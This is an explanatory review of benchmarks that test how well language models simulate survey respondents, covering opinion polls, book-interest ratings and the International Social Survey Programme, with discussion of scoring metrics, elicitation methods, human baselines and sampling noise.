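# Testing simulated survey answers outside politics: question sets, human baselines and the effect of subject matter

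## What these benchmarks measure and why the first ones centred on politics

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey as a given person or group would. Researchers began testing the idea in earnest around 2022. It is attractive because a survey of a few thousand people costs money and takes weeks, while a model returns its answers almost at once. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals that range from trying out a study design before real people see it to standing in for small minorities and other groups that pollsters struggle to reach.

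All of this depends on the simulated answers resembling the real ones, and a benchmark measures how closely they do. It starts with a question set, which is a list of survey questions and their answer options. One question from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks whether organic fruit and vegetables are better for a person's health than conventionally grown ones, worse, or neither. The researcher gives the model this question together with a persona prompt, which describes the person or group whose answers it should simulate. The prompt in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) is typical. It lists a person's age, race, education, party and ideology, then instructs the model to answer as this person would. The researcher then compares the model's answers with the human reference, which is the set of answers given by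 real people who fit the same description. The simulation's fidelity is how closely the two match. Fidelity does not measure the model's knowledge of nutrition, so if most people in the described group are wrong about organic food, a faithful simulation gives the same wrong answer.

### From simulated voters to opinion polls

The study that set the pattern was about voting. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) wrote short first-person backstories using the details of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue each backstory to a choice of presidential candidate. Averaged over the sample, GPT-3 gave the Republican 39.1 per cent of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4 in the survey. The figures were 43.2 against 47.7 for 2016, and 47.2 against 41.2 for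 2020. The error grew from about one point to six, and GPT-3 went from underestimating the Republican share in the first two elections to overestimating it in 2020.

The averages also combine very different kinds of voter. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched the reported vote of strong partisans 97 per cent of the time, but that of independents only 53 to 62 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance. They did not expect the model to match every individual, and they limited their claims to US politics.

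Some early work was outside politics. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) re-ran classic experiments with models as participants, varying little more than the participant's surname and title. For surveys, however, the next two question sets came from opinion polling, and most later benchmarks either reuse them or are framed in contrast to them.

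Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls of Americans from 2017 to 2021. It has 1,498 questions, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They mainly wanted to know whose views a model expresses without a persona, and they called OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark because it is not clear that developers should want a model to match public opinion perfectly. They also tested personas, and found that most of the nine models moved modestly closer to a group's answers when told to respond as a member of it, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

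A few months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their GlobalOpinionQA, made at the AI company Anthropic, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on beliefs and values. The researchers asked the model how someone from a named country would answer. This moved its answers in roughly the expected direction, but sometimes much too far. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent of the time without a persona and 73.9 per cent of the time when answering as a Russian. About 31 per cent of actual Russians chose that option, while 42.1 per cent said it was morally acceptable, an answer the model gave only 0.5 per cent of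 the time as a Russian.

### Why politics came first

The first benchmarks centred on politics partly because the data already existed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, lists the instruments that researchers have used to test models on attitudes. Most are large existing surveys, including American, Canadian and European ones and a survey of Russian elites. Durmus and colleagues said such surveys were convenient because social scientists had already written the questions, people in many countries had already answered them, and a program could score the multiple-choice replies. Election surveys also let Argyle and colleagues check their simulated voters against decades of known patterns in how Americans vote.

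The other reason is that people's politics are unusually easy to predict from a description of them. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this with ordinary regression before involving any language model. The information the election survey recorded about its respondents accounted for 71.9 per cent of the variation in their 2012 presidential vote. They ran the same kind of analysis on ten datasets of text ratings, for instance for toxicity, politeness or irony. Information about the raters accounted for between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

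That comparison slightly favours politics, because the election survey recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, whereas seven of the ten rating collections had only demographics. But richer descriptions can't fully explain the difference, since the toxicity collection that reached 10.6 per cent also had all three kinds of information.

This matters for simulation because a persona prompt can help only to the extent that the answer is predictable from the persona. Hu and Collier tested this on 21 election-survey questions, chosen so that some were easy to predict from the respondent's description and others hard. The persona-prompted models did better on questions where a regression on those descriptions explained more of the variation in answers. One of the best models captured about 81 per cent of the variation that the regression could explain. Where the regression explained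 less than a tenth of the variation, the models' share often fell to zero. No model can recover information that the description doesn't contain, though newer models than the Llama 2 and GPT-4 generation tested here may get more from a weak description.

Politics was therefore a favourable place to start, and a good result there is weak evidence about anything else. Hullman and colleagues describe a common line of reasoning in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in a related setting where they have no human data. They argue that the first result does not rule out systematic error in the second setting. Testing the model on questions in other domains (subject areas such as health or consumer taste) at least lets researchers measure how well it matches people there instead of assuming that it does.

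The early question sets were only partly political. Santurkar and colleagues sorted OpinionQA by topic, allowing a question to fall under several headings, and only 112 of the 1,498 questions came under political issues. Science had 160, family and relationships 114, personal finance 45 and personal health 29. Some of these questions are about private life, such as how often the respondent worries about debt. Others are closer to public controversy than their heading suggests. The example given for religion is whether a decline in organised religion is good or bad for society, which a pollster could equally have put in a section on politics.

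GlobalOpinionQA focuses even more on politics. It used the language model itself to assign topics to its questions, and most fell under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries".

The selection of questions then shifted the material back towards disagreement. To test personas, Santurkar and colleagues used 500 OpinionQA questions on which the groups frequently differ. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto later drew the OpinionQA sample for *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) from those 500. That suits a test of whether a model can tell groups apart, but it probably also makes the sample more partisan than the full set, because Americans' survey answers tend to divide by party.

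### Scoring an answer distribution

Most of these benchmarks score a model on a group's answer distribution, the share of the group that chooses each option. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that they do not overlap. Suppose that 50 per cent of a group choose option A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C, and that the model's figures are 70, 20 and 10. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and half their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. This means that a fifth of the simulated group would have to change their answers for the distributions to match.

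A distance of 0.20 is worse than an uninformed guess would achieve, even though the model put the three options in the right order. Giving each option a third would be off by 16.7, 3.3 and 13.3 points, for a distance of 0.167. Total variation distance heavily penalises overconfidence, which the early models showed. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested without a persona gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of people in the United States chose it. The gap on that option alone puts the distance from American opinion at about 0.40 or more.

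A raw distance therefore has to be compared with other scores. A floor is the score of a simple predictor that a useful simulation should beat. The predictor might assign equal shares to every answer or, more demandingly, use a demographic lookup, which returns the usual answer of real people with the same age, sex, education and so on. A human ceiling measures how well human data predict human data, using either repeat answers from the same people or a second sample. Some benchmarks add human guessers, who estimate the group's answers under the same conditions as the model.

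Total variation distance also ignores how far apart answers are on the response scale. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and a model that always says "not at all" both score 1, the worst possible, although the first is nearer. For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move. With four ordered options and scores from 0 to 1, the first model would score 0.33 and the second 1. However, this measure needs options with a natural order, which a list of candidates or brands lacks. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, so scores from the two founding question sets are not on a common scale.

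### Matching a group and matching a person

Everything so far concerns group-level fidelity. Individual-level fidelity means that the model gives the answer each particular person gave, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If 60 per cent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always predicts yes is right about 60 per cent of them, but it predicts a unanimous group, which is a distance of 0.40 from the true distribution. A model that instead assigns yes and no at random in the proportions 60 to 40 reduces that distance to zero, but it is right about only 52 per cent of people (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4).

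People whose answers don't fit their description also limit how accurately any model can predict individual responses. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, looked for the hardest cases in the 2016 election survey and found a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Trump, and an extremely conservative strong Republican in Texas who reported voting for Clinton. The most reasonable prediction from either description would be wrong. Such cases affect group estimates less, because a model can predict that a small share of strong Democrats voted for Trump without identifying which ones.

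### Getting an answer out of the model

When a language model takes a survey, the researcher has to decide what counts as its answer. This choice, called the elicitation method, can matter as much as the choice of model. The simplest method is to ask the model for one choice. Another is to ask repeatedly and count the choices. A third uses token probabilities. A model produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so the probabilities it gives to "A", "B" and "C" can serve as an answer distribution. A fourth method is to ask the model to state the distribution in its reply, for example that 45 per cent of the group would choose C.

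OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both relied on token probabilities. Meister and colleagues showed a weakness of this method by telling models how biased a coin was and asking for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were badly wrong, even though the prompt gave the right figure. Models came much closer when they wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the chances in words.

The same thing happened with real survey questions. Averaged over three question sets, GPT-4's distance from the human reference was 0.550 when measured by token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty choices in a row, and 0.229 when it stated the distribution directly. Giving every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.363. A researcher who used token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 did worse than equal shares, but one who used either of the other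 methods would have concluded that it did clearly better. Part of the 0.278 is sampling noise, since even thirty draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. Putting everything on the group's most popular answer scored about 0.71, worse than any of the models, even though the researcher has to know that answer in advance.

Ahnert and colleagues compared the options more thoroughly, using eight elicitation methods, ten openly available models and 32 million simulated answers. Forcing the model to pick one valid option generally worked best for matching individuals, while asking it to state a distribution of answers was the most reliable for matching groups. Token probabilities were often worse for both, and reversing the options or labelling them with letters changed many of the answers. All four surveys asked about political attitudes in the United States or Germany,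 and the study left open whether the same methods would work best on other subjects.

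## Interest in books: a new question set, with people as guessers

Meister and colleagues averaged their scores over three question sets. Two are the polling collections OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The third, NYT Book Opinions, asks people whether they would read a particular book. They built it because they found no public dataset on how groups differ in ordinary tastes such as product preferences, and they used it to see whether findings about political and cultural opinions carry over to other subjects.

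The question set covers 235 titles from a New York Times selection of the top books of the past two decades, each with its author, genre and a short summary. The raters were 346 people recruited on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each rater saw 26 books and answered the same question about every one: "Given the summary of this book, how likely are you to read it?" The four options ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For each book, the human reference is the share of Democrats, Republicans, men or women who chose each rating.

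Only the book changes from one question to the next, whereas a polling collection mixes scales and phrasings. Pew publishes its poll results, so models may have been trained on them. They are unlikely to have been trained on these book ratings, because nobody had asked people about these books in this form before. The choice of raters is a weakness, because Prolific workers are not a random sample of Democrats or of men. Even a model that described American Democrats perfectly would predict the Prolific ratings somewhat inaccurately.

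### How political the books are

The set is less political than an opinion poll, but interest in some of the books still differs by party. Meister and colleagues looked for the books with the largest gaps between Republicans and Democrats. Republicans were more interested in *Redeployment*, Phil Klay's stories drawing on the Iraq war, and *Washington's Crossing*, David Hackett Fischer's book about the American Revolutionary War. Democrats preferred Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* and Kate Walbert's *A Short History of Women*.

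Some of the gaps are probably due to chance. Fewer than 20 people from each party rated each book. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two average ratings therefore has a standard error of about a third of a point. Among 235 books, chance alone would then produce a largest gap of nearly a full point on the 1-to-4 scale. Still, chance would be unlikely to put a Democratic president's memoir on one list and two books about soldiers on the other.

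Meister and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.05 between Democrats and Republicans and 0.15 between men and women. The first figure could reflect a partisan split, or only that taste in books is personal, since two Democrats might agree with each other no more than a Democrat and a Republican do.

The choice of groups also brings in politics, since two of the four are political parties. A model estimating how Republicans would rate a novel must infer literary taste from a political label. Education or reading habits would probably be more informative, but the prompts don't mention them.

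### Three question sets, three methods, three prompts

Meister and colleagues tested every combination of the three question sets, three elicitation methods (token probabilities, thirty answers written out in a row, and a stated distribution) and three kinds of prompt. The first kind names no group. The second is a persona prompt for a group such as Democrats. The third is a few-shot prompt (one with worked examples), which names the group and gives its real answers to five similar questions, or its ratings of five similar books. To stop models from copying the answer to a near-duplicate question, the researchers found the ten most similar questions and kept the five with the most distinct answers.

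They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Opus and Haiku from Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3 70B, all released by mid-2024. They left out smaller and older models that could not keep to the required format. Llama 2 70B, for instance, produced a usable sequence of answers only 3 per cent of the time.

The crossing lets a reader check whether a result for books depends on how the researchers got the answer out of the model, but the question sets still differ in how they were selected. The 100 OpinionQA questions came from the pool of 500 contentious ones, and the 100 from GlobalOpinionQA were those with the widest disagreement between countries. All 235 books stayed in, including those that appeal equally to both parties. Naming the group can help only where groups differ, so this selection alone would make persona prompts look more useful for opinions than for books.

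### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4 was not alone in doing better when it stated a distribution than when it wrote out thirty answers: all five models did. Meister and colleagues call the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap and define it as a ratio of total variation distances:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{distance when writing out thirty answers}}{\text{distance when stating the distribution}}-1$$

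GPT-4's gap was about 21 per cent. Opus had the largest, about 44 per cent, and GPT-3.5 the smallest, about 9 per cent. GPT-3.5's stated distributions were the worst of the five, which left less room for its written-out answers to be worse, so its small gap is little evidence of good performance.

Sampling noise accounts for part of the gap. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4 had drawn thirty answers at random from the distributions it stated, its distance would have risen from 0.229 to between 0.24 and 0.26 because of noise, a gap of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. So noise might explain up to about half of GPT-4's gap and a much smaller part of Opus's.

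The gap between the two methods varied even more across models on the books alone. Opus averaged 0.246 when stating distributions and 0.409, or 66 per cent higher, when writing out answers, while GPT-3.5 did about equally well either way.

Simulations usually use a third method, in which the researcher asks for one answer at a time, under many personas, and adds up the replies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this method with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 100 OpinionQA questions. They asked the same persona the same question fifty times, and got the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the persona-question pairs. Adding up the answers of 100 personas gave an average distance of 0.46, whereas one request for the whole distribution gave 0.22. Matching the personas to Pew's respondents did not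 help.

Jang and colleagues found that the personas did worse than GPT-4o's stated distributions even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were worst (0.494 against 0.339). This suggests that the stated distributions' advantage is not limited to questions the model has good information about.

They traced much of the problem to post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The developers of OLMo 2, an openly available model, released versions from each step of post-training. When Jang and colleagues asked these versions to sample from simple distributions, the average distance rose at every step, from 0.236 before post-training to 0.442 at the end. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) likewise found in three model families that the usual post-training can make models worse at matching varied human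 answers.

Post-training seems to make models worse at answering survey questions as individual respondents but better at stating the distribution of answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. When the models answered as individual respondents, the average distance from the human reference was 0.25 to 0.27 for the original models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained versions. When the models stated a distribution, the post-trained version was better in two of the three pairs.

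Further training can repair some of the damage. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model that a coin lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. After they trained it to match target distributions, that probability fell to 4 per cent.

More recent models have a related gap. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares how well models judge the direction of an effect on people's behaviour with how well they reproduce that effect when they simulate the people. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 at judging and 0.453 at simulating, and every other model also scored lower at simulating.

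The practical advice for researchers who need only group-level figures is to ask the model for the distribution of answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions for this reason, citing Meister and colleagues. Later tests across domains complicate the advice. A stated distribution contains no individual respondents, so researchers who want them have to draw them from it with an ordinary random-number generator.

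### People doing the same task

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how groups would answer. They took the idea from research by Daniel Yudkin, Stephen Hawkins and Tim Dixon on the "perception gap", which is the difference between the share of people a respondent thinks hold a view and the share who do.

They recruited 246 guessers for OpinionQA and 374 for the books, again on Prolific. Each guesser first answered the question personally, then divided 100 per cent among the options to estimate how the named group would answer. Some guessers also saw the group's answers to five similar questions, as the models did in the few-shot condition. Each question received four estimates. Answering first, which the models did not do, may have pulled some estimates towards the guesser's own view.

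About 70 per cent of the guessers were Democrats and nearly two thirds were women, so they were not a cross-section of Americans. Meister and colleagues recruited only from the groups they were studying, so that they could compare people's guesses about their own group with their guesses about another. People were about as accurate for other groups as for their own. For OpinionQA questions without examples, guesses about one's own group were 0.297 from the human reference on average, and guesses about other groups 0.322. For books, guesses about one's own group were slightly further off, at 0.281 compared with 0.273. Neither difference was statistically significant.

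Meister and colleagues collected no human guesses for GlobalOpinionQA because they did not expect their guessers to have the detailed knowledge needed to estimate opinion in countries such as Pakistan or Japan. A poor human score would mainly have reflected how little Americans know about other countries.

The human comparison therefore covers only OpinionQA and the book questions. With stated distributions, the average distance over those two sets was 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Opus, 0.225 for Llama 3 70B and 0.235 for Haiku. People averaged 0.250, slightly better than GPT-3.5 at 0.259. Equal shares average 0.302 over these two American sets, which is the right baseline here because the 0.363 figure covers all three sets. GPT-4's distance is about a third below that baseline, and the human distance is about a sixth below it.

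Meister and colleagues describe the human figure of 0.250 as an average "over annotators per question", which does not make it quite clear what the figure measures. They may have averaged the four guesses and scored the result, or scored each guess and averaged the scores. The first method gives people an advantage, because individual errors partly cancel out.

Judging by the separate figures for own-group and other-group guesses, they probably did average the guesses first. Those eight figures have a mean of 0.276, and if both question sets and both kinds of instruction count equally, no mix of own-group and other-group guesses could bring it down to 0.250. So the human score is probably that of a crowd of four, and GPT-4's lead over one typical person is probably larger than it appears in the published ranking. A larger crowd might well have done better.

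### Whether beating the guessers is an achievement

Meister and colleagues call the human baseline weak and point out that nobody should base a social survey on people's guesses about what others think. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 easily beat the guessers with a distance of 0.181, but that still means nearly a fifth of the simulated group would have to change their answers to match the real group.

People can be badly wrong about each other. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey in 125 countries underestimated the share of others who would give 1 per cent of their household income to address climate change, on average by 28.7 percentage points. A model could guess much better than these respondents and still be far from the truth.

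Models can also pick up people's misconceptions, because the text they train on contains what people believe about other groups as well as what those groups say about themselves. When the climate researchers gave models information about each country, the models reproduced the broad geographical pattern of the misperception. Reproducing misperceptions is useful for studying them, and *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) sets out to create simulated partisans who misjudge the other side as real ones do. But it is a problem if the aim is to learn what the other side really thinks. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compares models' estimates of the two American parties' positions with Democrats' and Republicans' own answers and with people's guesses. The models mostly exaggerated both parties' positions, even relative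 to the guesses.

The models and the human guessers both overestimated Democrats' interest in books, though the guessers did so to a lesser degree. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13 per cent of the time and "very likely" 25 per cent of the time. The real figures were 33 and 12 per cent. The models had apparently picked up a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. When people and models are wrong in the same direction, the error can be detected only by comparing their answers with the real ratings.

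The guessers are still useful as a minimum standard, because there is little reason to use a model for this purpose if it cannot match four strangers paid 12 dollars an hour. Of the five models, only GPT-3.5 failed to meet that standard.

### How large the difference between books and opinions is

The averages so far combine two question sets on which the models behaved very differently. The table below separates them, using Meister and colleagues' per-dataset results for stated distributions. The five-model rows are simple averages of those results. The ranges for people run between their results when guessing about their own group and their results when guessing about others.

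| Average total variation distance | OpinionQA | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.381 | 0.223 |
| Five models, no group named | 0.414 | 0.232 |
| Five models, group named | 0.232 | 0.265 |
| Five models, group named, five examples | 0.203 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4, group named | 0.181 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4, group named, five examples | 0.179 | 0.208 |
| People, group named | 0.297–0.322 | 0.273–0.281 |
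| People, group named, five examples | 0.278–0.283 | 0.236–0.237 |

On opinions, the models with persona prompts were 39 per cent closer to the human reference than a guess of equal shares for every option, but on books they were 19 per cent further away than that guess. Their own distance from the reference was only 0.033 greater on books than on opinions, and with examples the difference shrank to 0.011. Equal shares are a better guess for books, where they miss by 0.223, than for OpinionQA, where they miss by 0.381, because people's ratings of a book tend to spread over all four options. None of the five models beat equal shares on books when the prompt gave only the name of the group. With five examples, four of them did, by at most 0.016.

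On the books, all five models were closer to a group's ratings when the prompt did not mention the group. Naming the group increased Opus's distance from 0.210 to 0.285 and GPT-4's from 0.230 to 0.248. The same thing happened when the models wrote out thirty answers, where Opus's distance rose from 0.316 to 0.483. On OpinionQA, by contrast, naming the group cut the average distance of the stated distributions by almost half.

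Meister and colleagues conclude that it is harder to steer a model towards a group's views outside politics and culture. Their results are consistent with that, but part of the contrast must come from how the questions were selected. When questions are chosen because groups disagree on them, an answer that ignores the group will usually be far off, so naming the group can improve it a lot. On the book questions, the models started from 0.232 and had much less room to improve.

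The stereotype that Democrats are keen readers probably explains much of the loss of accuracy. The models underestimated the share of Democrats answering "very unlikely" by 20 percentage points, which is enough to put the average distance for Democrats at 0.20 or more. Five examples removed most of the excess error, perhaps because they showed how rarely people say they are very likely to read a book. People's guesses improved in the same way.

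This suggests a tougher baseline than equal shares, one that averages the group's rating distributions over all the books and predicts the result for every title. It would get the general level of enthusiasm right without any information about individual books. A model would have to beat this baseline to show that it can predict which books a group likes, but the published comparisons do not include it.

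### What eighteen ratings per book can show

The human reference for the books is imprecise because each group gave few ratings per book. The 346 raters produced about 38 ratings per book in total. Meister and colleagues put the figure for each group at 18, but their counts of raters imply about 18 for Democrats, 19 for Republicans, 23 for women and only 14 or 15 for men.

Imagine a model that gave the exact probability of each rating among all people like the raters in a group. It would still not score zero, because eighteen people almost never reproduce those probabilities exactly. If $p_i$ is the true share for option $i$ and $n$ people rate the book, the expected distance is approximately

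$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The formula follows from the sampling error of a percentage. The observed share for each option has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$, and the average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) times its standard deviation. Adding these average errors across the options and halving the total gives the formula. Arabi and colleagues use an expression of the same form for the opposite case, where the target is exact and the model is sampled a limited number of times.

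These estimates are the author's own, not from Meister and colleagues. If true opinion were evenly spread over the four ratings, a perfect model would score about 0.11 with 38 ratings per book, 0.16 with 19, and about 0.18 with the 14 or 15 from men. These figures are slightly too high because real ratings are less evenly spread. For thirty draws, the formula gives 0.126 with an even spread, but Meister and colleagues measured 0.115 on the actual book ratings. After scaling down to correct for this, a perfect model would score about 0.15 on average across the four groups.

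Scores on the books therefore usefully range only from about 0.15, for a perfect model, to 0.223, for equal shares. With five examples, GPT-4 scores 0.208, about a fifth of the way from equal shares to a perfect model. The useful range on OpinionQA is roughly five times as wide, because Pew's polls normally have thousands of respondents, and with 1,000 people in a group the noise is only about 0.02.

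Noise of this size is enough to account for the raw difference between the two domains. The noise and a model's own error sometimes cancel out, so one can't simply be subtracted from the total to get the other. If they are independent and roughly normal, the square of the total is about the sum of their squares. Removing the noise on that basis lowers the models' 0.265 on books to about 0.22 and barely changes their 0.232 on OpinionQA. By this estimate, the persona-prompted models were no further from people's true taste in books than from their true opinions.

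Equal shares still predict better than the models after the correction. The same noise in the ratings affects both predictors, and without it equal shares would score about 0.16 or 0.17, still well below the models' 0.22. The poor performance of persona prompts on books is therefore a firmer result than the difference in raw distance between books and opinions.

Adding raters would reduce the noise in the reference only slowly, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of raters. Reducing the noise to 0.05 would take up to 190 ratings of each book from each group, about ten times as many as Meister and colleagues collected.

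## Ten subjects from one international survey programme

Benchmarks built on large existing surveys avoid the book set's shortage of raters. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is built from one of the largest, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP).

Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the programme in 1984. It now has 45 member countries, according to *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*, a page by GESIS, the German institute that archives the data. Since 1985 it has run one survey a year, usually on a single subject, and more than a million people have taken part. According to another GESIS page, *module development*, delegates from the member countries choose a subject three years ahead and elect a group to draft the questionnaire. The group tests new questions before the delegates approve the final version. Subjects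 are repeated after some years, and a survey counts as a repeat only if two-thirds of its questions come from earlier ones.

This question set differs from the OpinionQA samples because nobody picked its questions for how sharply groups disagree on them.

### From 481,629 respondents to 5,000

SocioBench covers ten domains: citizenship, the environment, family and gender roles, health and health care, national identity, religion, the role of government, social inequality, social networks, and work. About half of these are political in a broad sense.

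Wang and colleagues first removed open-ended questions and invalid responses such as "not applicable", which left 555 closed questions. The full data cover 481,629 respondents. To keep testing costs down, they sampled about 1 per cent of these respondents, grouping them by country and then choosing at random within each country. This gave 5,000 people, 500 for each domain. Each person answered only the 46 to 60 questions from one domain.

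The countries have nearly equal weight. In the citizenship sample, 28 countries have 15 respondents each and five have 16, so Iceland counts about as much as India. Fifteen people are far too few to estimate a country's answer distribution, but the sample seems large enough for scoring individual answers, which is what Wang and colleagues do. The small model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 34.21 per cent with 5,000 respondents and 34.32 per cent with 20,000. Its scores in single domains changed more, with family rising from 31.89 to 33.19 per cent.

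The persona prompt is much longer than the party labels in the book test. It lists more than 40 details about a real respondent, including country, age, schooling, occupation, income, religion, attendance at services and the party they voted for. The model must choose one option and justify it in six to ten sentences. Its accuracy is the percentage of questions on which it picks the same option as the respondent.

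### Accuracy with and without the help of chance

Average accuracy ranged from 33 to 39 per cent across the 14 models. GPT-4o reached 38.51 per cent, about the same as the two best open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B at 38.52 and Llama-3.3-70B at 38.41. All 14 date from between spring 2024 and spring 2025 and are well behind current models, so the absolute scores may be out of date. Larger models did somewhat better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 33.35 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 37.24 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter model. Letting two Qwen3 models reason before answering added less than a percentage point.

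Wang and colleagues report that accuracy differs significantly between domains, citing 44.30 per cent for GPT-4o on citizenship and 36.16 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B on health. GPT-4o scored 35.33 per cent on health, so the gap within that one model is slightly wider, at about nine points.

Part of that gap arises because the domains differ in how many options their questions offer, and a question with three options is easier to guess correctly than one with seven. Random guessing would be right 25.93 per cent of the time on citizenship but only 18.65 per cent on social networks. Wang and colleagues publish these figures but do not subtract them from the models' scores. The last column of the table gives GPT-4o's scores after that subtraction.

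| Domain | Survey year | Countries | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Random guessing (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2018 | 30 | 40.76 | 20.84 | 19.92 |
| Citizenship | 2014 | 33 | 44.30 | 25.93 | 18.37 |
| Social networks | 2017 | 28 | 36.69 | 18.65 | 18.04 |
| Family | 2012 | 39 | 39.14 | 21.58 | 17.56 |
| Social inequality | 2019 | 25 | 36.62 | 20.25 | 16.37 |
| Role of government | 2016 | 30 | 39.86 | 23.64 | 16.22 |
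| Work | 2015 | 35 | 38.94 | 22.99 | 15.95 |
| Health | 2021 | 28 | 35.33 | 21.24 | 14.09 |
| Environment | 2020 | 28 | 37.07 | 23.22 | 13.85 |
| National identity | 2013 | 35 | 36.35 | 23.02 | 13.33 |

Religion moves from second place to first, social networks rise from seventh to third, and the role of government falls from third to sixth. Health is no longer last. The other models show the same shift. Citizenship has the highest raw accuracy for all 14 models, but it does not rank first for any of them after subtraction. Religion then ranks first for ten models and social networks for four.

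Subtraction is only one way to correct for chance. Another, similar to the Cohen's kappa that Meister and colleagues used for books, asks how much of the available room above chance the model has filled:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}$$

On this measure GPT-4o scores 25.2 per cent on religion and 24.8 on citizenship, and family narrowly passes social networks for third place. The order at the top changes if accuracy is divided by chance instead, with social networks first at 1.97 times the guessing rate and religion second at 1.96. On all three measures GPT-4o does badly on health, the environment and national identity, though dividing by chance puts health only eighth of the ten subjects.

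Some of the differences are also too small to matter. GPT-4o's accuracy varies between respondents with a standard deviation of roughly nine points, so with 500 respondents each domain's average has a standard error of about 0.4. A gap of about a point or less between two domains could therefore come from the sampling of respondents. Inequality, government and work are effectively tied. The choice of 50 or 60 questions to represent a whole subject adds uncertainty too, probably more than the choice of respondents does.

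### How much of the score needs a persona

Random guessing is a low baseline. Always predicting the most popular answer to each question would usually score much higher, without using any information about the respondent. Wang and colleagues did not test this method, but a later reuse of their data gives an idea of what it might score.

*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 114 of the SocioBench questions. Given only the question and its options, the models were right about 32 per cent of the time. A persona prompt with eight details about the respondent raised this to between 33.7 and 34.6 per cent. If guessing would score about 22 per cent on these questions, as it does on the full set, then the question alone accounted for roughly ten of the twelve points above chance. Two of the three models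 were newer than those in the original test, but they did no better than Llama-3.1-8B.

Cao and colleagues also trained the same models on real answers to the other SocioBench questions without any information about the respondents. These models scored 37.3 to 37.6 per cent on the 114 new questions, about one percentage point below GPT-4o's score on the full set when given more than 40 personal details. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it suggests that a model can get close to the best published accuracy by learning how people in general answer surveys.

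For Llama-3.1-8B, the training raised accuracy from 34.6 per cent with a persona prompt to 37.3 per cent without one, but it also increased the Wasserstein distance from the real answer distributions from 0.216 to 0.262. A model can raise its accuracy by giving everyone the popular answer. Wang and colleagues compared answer distributions on ten questions about family and health. Human answers clustered on a few options, and the models mostly exaggerated the clustering. Llama-3.3-70B, which had one of the three best accuracy scores, exaggerated it most.

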